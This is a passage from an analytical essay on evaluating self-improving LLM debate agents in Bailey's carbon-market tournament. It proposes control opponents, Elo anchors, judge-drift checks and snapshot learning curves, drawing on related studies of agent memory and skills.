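Evaluators could also test agents on past cases. They could describe an offset project as it stood on the day of its approval, ask each agent what was likely to go wrong, and compare the answers with later audits. The audits would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the agent might remember them. A match would be good evidence of expertise, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret. In Mishra and colleagues' larger test, an automatic judge rated over 70% of the models' solutions successful, yet fewer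 than 19% matched the published solution. The solutions that were rated successful but didn't match may include both valid alternatives and ones that only look valid.

Bailey's saved agents could take all these tests. If the agents that rewrote their personas also made better forecasts and fewer factual errors than the baseline, their higher ratings would be more likely to reflect expertise. If they did no better, the ratings would have to reflect either the judge's taste or skill at the parts of the question that nobody can check.

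## Was it learning that raised the rating?

Even if experts checked GPT-4.1's verdicts and agreed that the agents with edited personas wrote better answers, that wouldn't show that the agents had learned anything from 45 rounds of discussion. Some of them answered from a different prompt than their opponents, had more text in their context, or had instructions that happened to suit the judge's criteria. Any of these differences could have raised a rating.

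### Two prompts in one tournament

Bailey gave the baseline one answering prompt and every agent with memory another:

| | Baseline | Agents with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A role name | Background, worldview, priorities, expertise, preferred evidence |
| Notes | None | Evidence, lessons and excerpts from earlier discussions |
| Question | Text only | Text, category and a line of context |
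| Permitted knowledge | General knowledge | Only what the agent has accumulated |
| What to show | Evidence, stakeholder perspectives, policy implications, strategy | The same, plus accumulated insight and an "evolved perspective" |

Both prompts ask for stakeholder perspectives and policy implications, which the judge's criteria reward, so these requests favour neither side. The request to display experience is more of a problem, because only the agents with memory received it and Bailey's prompt for the judge described the ideal author as an expert whose understanding came from "extensive engagement with these issues". An agent with no notes could follow the same instruction, for instance by mentioning lessons from past debates, and might win comparisons because of it.

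The limit on knowledge could instead have reduced the gaps, because the baseline may use everything its model learned in training, whereas an agent that obeys the memory prompt has only its notes. Since the prompts could have shifted the gaps in either direction, every comparison with the baseline is uncertain, including the estimate that the full Qwen3 agent should win 74% of decisive comparisons.

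Comparing memory alone with memory plus context evolution is much safer, because both agents answer from the same template, began with the same persona and retrieve the same types of notes. The content of their notes still differs, because they took part in separate discussions, and in one of these all the other participants were also editing their personas.

Bailey's design made sense for its aim, which was to produce agents that are more useful to people than a plain model. Someone choosing between the two wants to know which gives better answers, whatever the cause. Bailey paired agents with the same persona and switched off web search during the tournament to isolate what the agents had gained from discussion, and stopped an optional facilitator agent from speaking to the participants to make the results easier to interpret. The paper disclaims any causal identification beyond the experimental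 responses, but it also makes a causal claim when it names context editing as the primary driver of the improvement.

Bailey saved a copy of each agent before the first topic, when it had its full persona but no notes or edits. That copy would be a fairer baseline if it answered from the memory prompt, because it would then differ from the trained agent only in what the discussions had added.

### What the edits put into the prompt

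The two edited personas that Bailey prints in full contain hardly any facts about carbon markets. The Indigenous Rights Advocate's new text refers to case studies from Australia, Canada and Indonesia but gives no findings from them. Most of the edits change what the model is told to emphasise.

The new emphasis matches the judge's criteria. The Environmental Scientist began with the view that "we cannot afford to dilute environmental effectiveness for social or political considerations". After the last topic, its persona included equity, participatory governance and "power dynamics mapping". The judge, GPT-4.1, was told to look for recognition of affected communities and power dynamics, among other things. The agents never saw those instructions, so they weren't tailoring their personas to the judge, but a judge with these criteria would naturally prefer the later persona.

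Even the safest contrast therefore has another possible explanation. Several of the original personas were deliberately one-sided, and the agents with memory alone kept them. A Technology Positivist whose priorities include "algorithmic optimization over consultation" starts at a disadvantage when the judge rewards attention to competing interests. Context evolution may have helped mainly by removing that disadvantage. This explanation also fits the first tournament, where memory alone did no better than a baseline that had a role name but no one-sided worldview.

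Splitting the existing verdicts by persona could help test whether the edits mostly corrected one-sidedness. If they did, they should have helped the Technology Positivist, the Macro Economist and the Environmental Scientist more than the Civil Society Advocate, whose original persona already stressed participation and accountability. The published ratings can't show this difference because they combine all seven personas.

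Discussion can also pull agents' views towards the middle without teaching them anything. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss questions with known answers for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best-informed member, and they fell short even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The members tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and more compromise was associated with worse results.

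By the ninth topic, Bailey's Technology Positivist and Indigenous Rights Advocate were both recommending adaptive metrics, feedback loops and hybrid governance. Bailey reads this as a shared set of methods the agents had worked out. It may equally be the kind of compromise that Pappu and colleagues observed in teams, which a judge looking for balance would reward, though a compromise may be the better answer to a wicked problem. Pappu and colleagues also measured the teams' joint answers, not what each member could do afterwards.

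An experimenter could distinguish learning from compromise by giving one persona a true but little-known fact before the discussions, such as how long consultation took on a particular project. If the other six later used the fact correctly in their answers, they would have learned it from the discussions.

### Opponents that would separate the explanations

Each rival explanation suggests an opponent for the agent with edited personas. These opponents should all use the memory prompt and start from the same original persona.

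| Opponent | What a clear win over it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Original persona with no notes | The different prompt as the whole explanation |
| Original persona with unrelated notes of equal length | The mere presence of more text |
| Original persona with one added sentence asking for trade-offs, power relations and affected communities | A change of emphasis that anyone could write in a minute |
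| Agent that studied the same topics and search results alone | Study without dialogue |

The answers should also be about the same length.

Because the software assembles the prompt from separate files, an evaluator could also swap those files between saved agents. One version would combine the edited persona with the notes of the agent that had only memory, and another would combine the original persona with the notes of the agent that edited itself. If the version with the edited persona rated higher, the edits would be responsible. If the version with the self-editing agent's notes rated higher, the agents that edited themselves would have had more useful discussions. This test would require new answers and verdicts but no new discussions.

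### Does it matter what the notes contain?

Irrelevant text can change an agent's behaviour. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, used GPT-4o-mini to control a car in a simple traffic simulator. The agent collected notes on eight practice drives and then attempted 100 new merges. The researchers compared two ways of storing the notes with no notes and with irrelevant text as long as the longer notes:

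| Added to the prompt | Merges without a collision | Without a collision, on time and at a reasonable speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 40% |
| Notes stored as plain text | 67% | 67% |
| Notes stored as graphs | 66% | 45% |
| Irrelevant text | 80% | 29% |

The agent crashed less often with the irrelevant text than with either kind of notes, because the irrelevant text made it slow down more often in the first few seconds. One sentence telling the agent to drive defensively raised the collision-free rate to 98%, the same as a script that always slowed down. But on the stricter score in the last column, the irrelevant text did worst and the plain-text notes did best.

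Even that advantage depended on a lucky set of practice drives. When Jia and Li repeated the experiment with nine other sets, neither kind of notes beat an empty prompt on any of them. Across all ten sets, notes lowered the share of merges without a collision by about 20 percentage points on average. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to other agents, because GPT-4o-mini is a weak driver and a stronger model avoided collisions at least 90% of the time with or without notes. An agent can raise a score that counts only collisions by being cautious, and a single sentence can make it cautious. In a judged tournament, a judge who rewards attention to fairness and power may be just as easy to satisfy, so the table should include the one-sentence opponent.

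Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test of notes in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They used four existing systems in which agents learn from experience. Some systems stored raw, step-by-step records of earlier attempts, and some stored condensed lessons. The researchers emptied these notes, corrupted them, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols.

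Agents usually did much worse when the raw records were missing or irrelevant, but changing the condensed lessons often made little difference. In one system that did tasks on websites and stored only condensed lessons, removing the lessons reduced the success rate, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols barely reduced it. So the agent benefited from the presence or format of the text, and hardly at all from the content of the lessons. Comparing the agent only with and without lessons would have made the whole gain look like learning.

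Zhao and colleagues found that many condensed lessons were too vague to guide a decision, and that the models gave more weight to the current task. Bailey's agents also rely largely on condensed reflections, and phrases such as "adaptive metrics over static benchmarks" are vague in the same way. This might explain why memory alone added nothing for Qwen3 in the first tournament. Zhao's findings are weaker evidence about the edited personas, because a model may follow a description of itself more closely than a list of past lessons.

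But irrelevant text doesn't always help. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents 111 tasks from real software projects, varied only the notes, and used automatic tests to measure success. Everyday sentences with no software content lowered the success rates of three models by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. Notes that had already helped another model on the same task raised the success rates of five models by 0 to 4.5 points, but none of these gains was clearly different from zero. When existing memory systems chose the notes, they failed to beat an empty memory in 11 of 12 combinations of system and model.

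The difference between driving and coding probably comes from what the score rewards. An agent can avoid many collisions just by braking earlier, but it can't make faulty code pass its tests just by changing its style. An essay on carbon markets has no such tests, so a judged tournament is more exposed to the problem that Jia and Li found.

Unrelated notes can also handicap the opponent too much. In *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trained a model to question patients, randomly chosen past cases seemed to mislead the model. Beating an agent that has unrelated notes might therefore show only that such notes do harm. An evaluator also needs an opponent with no notes, and should expect the trained agent to beat both opponents.

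### Studying alone

An agent could write itself guidance without talking to anyone. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested whether such guidance helps, using sets of instructions and scripts, or "skills", for a wide range of practical tasks. On three combinations of agent software and model, including Codex with GPT-5.5, agents that wrote their own skills before starting had success rates 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than agents with no skills. Skills curated for the tasks raised the same agents' success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

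*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports a similar result for financial tasks. Self-written notes raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.371, a difference that could easily be chance, while curated notes raised it to 0.528. The curated notes helped most where they contained working programs for calculations, and added only 0.054 on tasks that involved analysing companies' fundamentals. Advice on environmental policy is closer to those tasks, since a program can't calculate how much say a village should have.

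Repeated revision seems to do better than a single attempt. The *Skill∞* (2026) system, which kept optimising its skills, passed 60.7% of its test tasks, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills, 45.5% for an agent without skills and 42.9% for one with self-generated skills. This modestly supports Bailey's idea, because it suggests that revising notes matters, not just having them. But an agent can tell which revisions work when its tasks have a pass mark, and Bailey's agents had only one another's statements and their own reflections to go on.

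In a solo version of Bailey's experiment, each agent would get the same nine topics and search summaries, write the same number of statements and reflections, and be allowed the same edits. To test whether an agent has to argue to benefit, another agent could read the full transcript of a discussion without taking part.

Suppose three such agents each face the original persona with no notes, and these are the results:

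| Agent | Share of decisive comparisons won | Ability above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated notes | 54% | 0.16 |
| Solitary study | 60% | 0.41 |
| Dialogue | 66% | 0.66 |

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, only about the last 0.25 of the gain is due to dialogue, and the agent that took part in discussions should beat the solitary one in about 56% of decisive comparisons. Detecting that lead with the usual reliability takes roughly 475 decisive comparisons, but Bailey's tournament could provide only about 100 comparisons per pair.

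### Questions from another field

Bailey expects discussion to help only on the subject discussed, and leaves transfer to other topics for future work. But the paper reports improvement in all the domains tested, including how to build coalitions and how to measure economic against environmental benefits. If the agents did equally well on those questions and on climate policy, they may have picked up a general way of writing about policy. The results table doesn't separate the domains, so it can't show whether the advantage is smaller on questions further from carbon markets.

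A better test would use questions about carbon markets, a related subject such as fishing quotas, and a remote one such as hospital waiting lists. Suppose the edited agent beats its original version in 66% of comparisons on carbon markets. If it wins 51% on hospitals, the gain depends on the subject, as expected if the agent had learned about carbon markets. If it wins 64% on hospitals, nearly all the gain must come from something general.

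An agent may still have learned something general, such as asking who bears the cost of a policy, which is useful in any field. *Metis* (2026) reports that experience stored as text carries over to unseen tasks more reliably than experience stored as program code, so some transfer from written notes would be unsurprising. But if the one-sentence opponent also wins 64% on hospital questions, the discussions taught the agent nothing general that a sentence couldn't have supplied.

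### A rating that rises while the agent stands still

A developer who tracks an agent's Elo rating through monthly tournaments can mistake an opponent's decline for the agent's improvement, because the rating depends on the opponents. Suppose agents A and B are both rated 1200 and each wins half their comparisons. A stays the same, but B rewrites its persona, gets worse, and now loses to A 75% of the time. With *K* at 32, A gains about 8 points per comparison at first, and the ratings keep separating until the gap reaches about 191 points, where the formula predicts a 75% score for A. Every point A gains is one B loses, so A ends up near 1295 and B near 1105.

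An anchor solves this. An anchor is a saved agent that stays in the pool unchanged, with its rating fixed. Here the old copy of B can serve, if the new B also loses to it 75% of the time:

| | Start | Later, without an anchor | Later, with the old B fixed at 1200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | 1200 | 1295 | 1200 |
| B, rewritten | 1200 | 1105 | 1009 |

With the anchor, A's rating stays at 1200 and the whole change appears in B's. The anchor also reveals the opposite case, in which every agent improves equally and no rating would change without it.

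In Bailey's results, the o4-mini baseline is rated 1094 in the second tournament and 1173 in the third. Nothing had happened to improve it, but weaker Qwen3 agents had joined the pool.

A change in the judge can also look like a change in the agents. Companies sometimes replace the model behind a name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in June 2023, so an evaluator should use one dated version of the judge throughout. The evaluator can check for changes by having the judge compare stored answers again. Suppose the judge preferred the newer answer in 60% of 200 pairs in January and in 66% of the same pairs in June. The answers are the same, so they can't explain the difference. Some of it may be random variation, but if a difference remains after the judge compares the pairs several more times, it comes from the judge.

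When a company withdraws the old judge, the evaluator can have the new one reassess all the old answers and recalculate every rating, provided someone has kept the answers. Keeping the agents is less reliable because a commercial model such as o4-mini may also become unavailable, although anyone with the weights of Qwen3-30b can run it indefinitely.

### From an endpoint to a curve

Bailey's saved copies of each agent come from ten points in time, but the tournament used only the last. An evaluator could have all ten copies answer the same questions, mix the answers so that the judge can't tell which came later, and plot each copy's ability against the number of topics completed. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 190 decisive comparisons, so testing the nine later copies against the first would take around 1,700 for each condition.

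The curve would test Bailey's explanation more directly than the final ratings do. Agents could edit their personas only after three discussions, so the snapshots taken after the first and second topics should have unedited personas even in the conditions with context evolution. If the edits caused the gain, these conditions should start level with the memory-only conditions and pull ahead later. A lead after the first topic would have to come from something else, such as a more useful discussion.

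Testing an agent only at the end can also miss a decline. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), one training run on six tasks reached an average score of 29.9 about halfway through and finished at 26.0. The peak probably exaggerates how good the agent ever was, because it is the highest of many noisy scores, but a single test at the end would have hidden the unsteady progress. Testing Bailey's saved snapshots could show whether nine topics were already too many.

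How the curve is calculated also matters. *Use and Disuse* (2026) plots cumulative accuracy as agents gain experience on tasks with known answers. This measure changes slowly because it includes all the early attempts. An agent that gets 50% of its first hundred tasks right and 70% of the next hundred has a cumulative accuracy of 60%, which understates its current ability. Testing every snapshot on the same set of questions avoids this problem.

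Comparing each snapshot only with the one before it is risky too. If every snapshot beats its predecessor 55% of the time, nine such steps imply that the last beats the first 86% of the time, but in a direct comparison it might win only 55%. The agent would then have kept changing in ways the judge prefers to the previous version, without getting much better than it was at the start.
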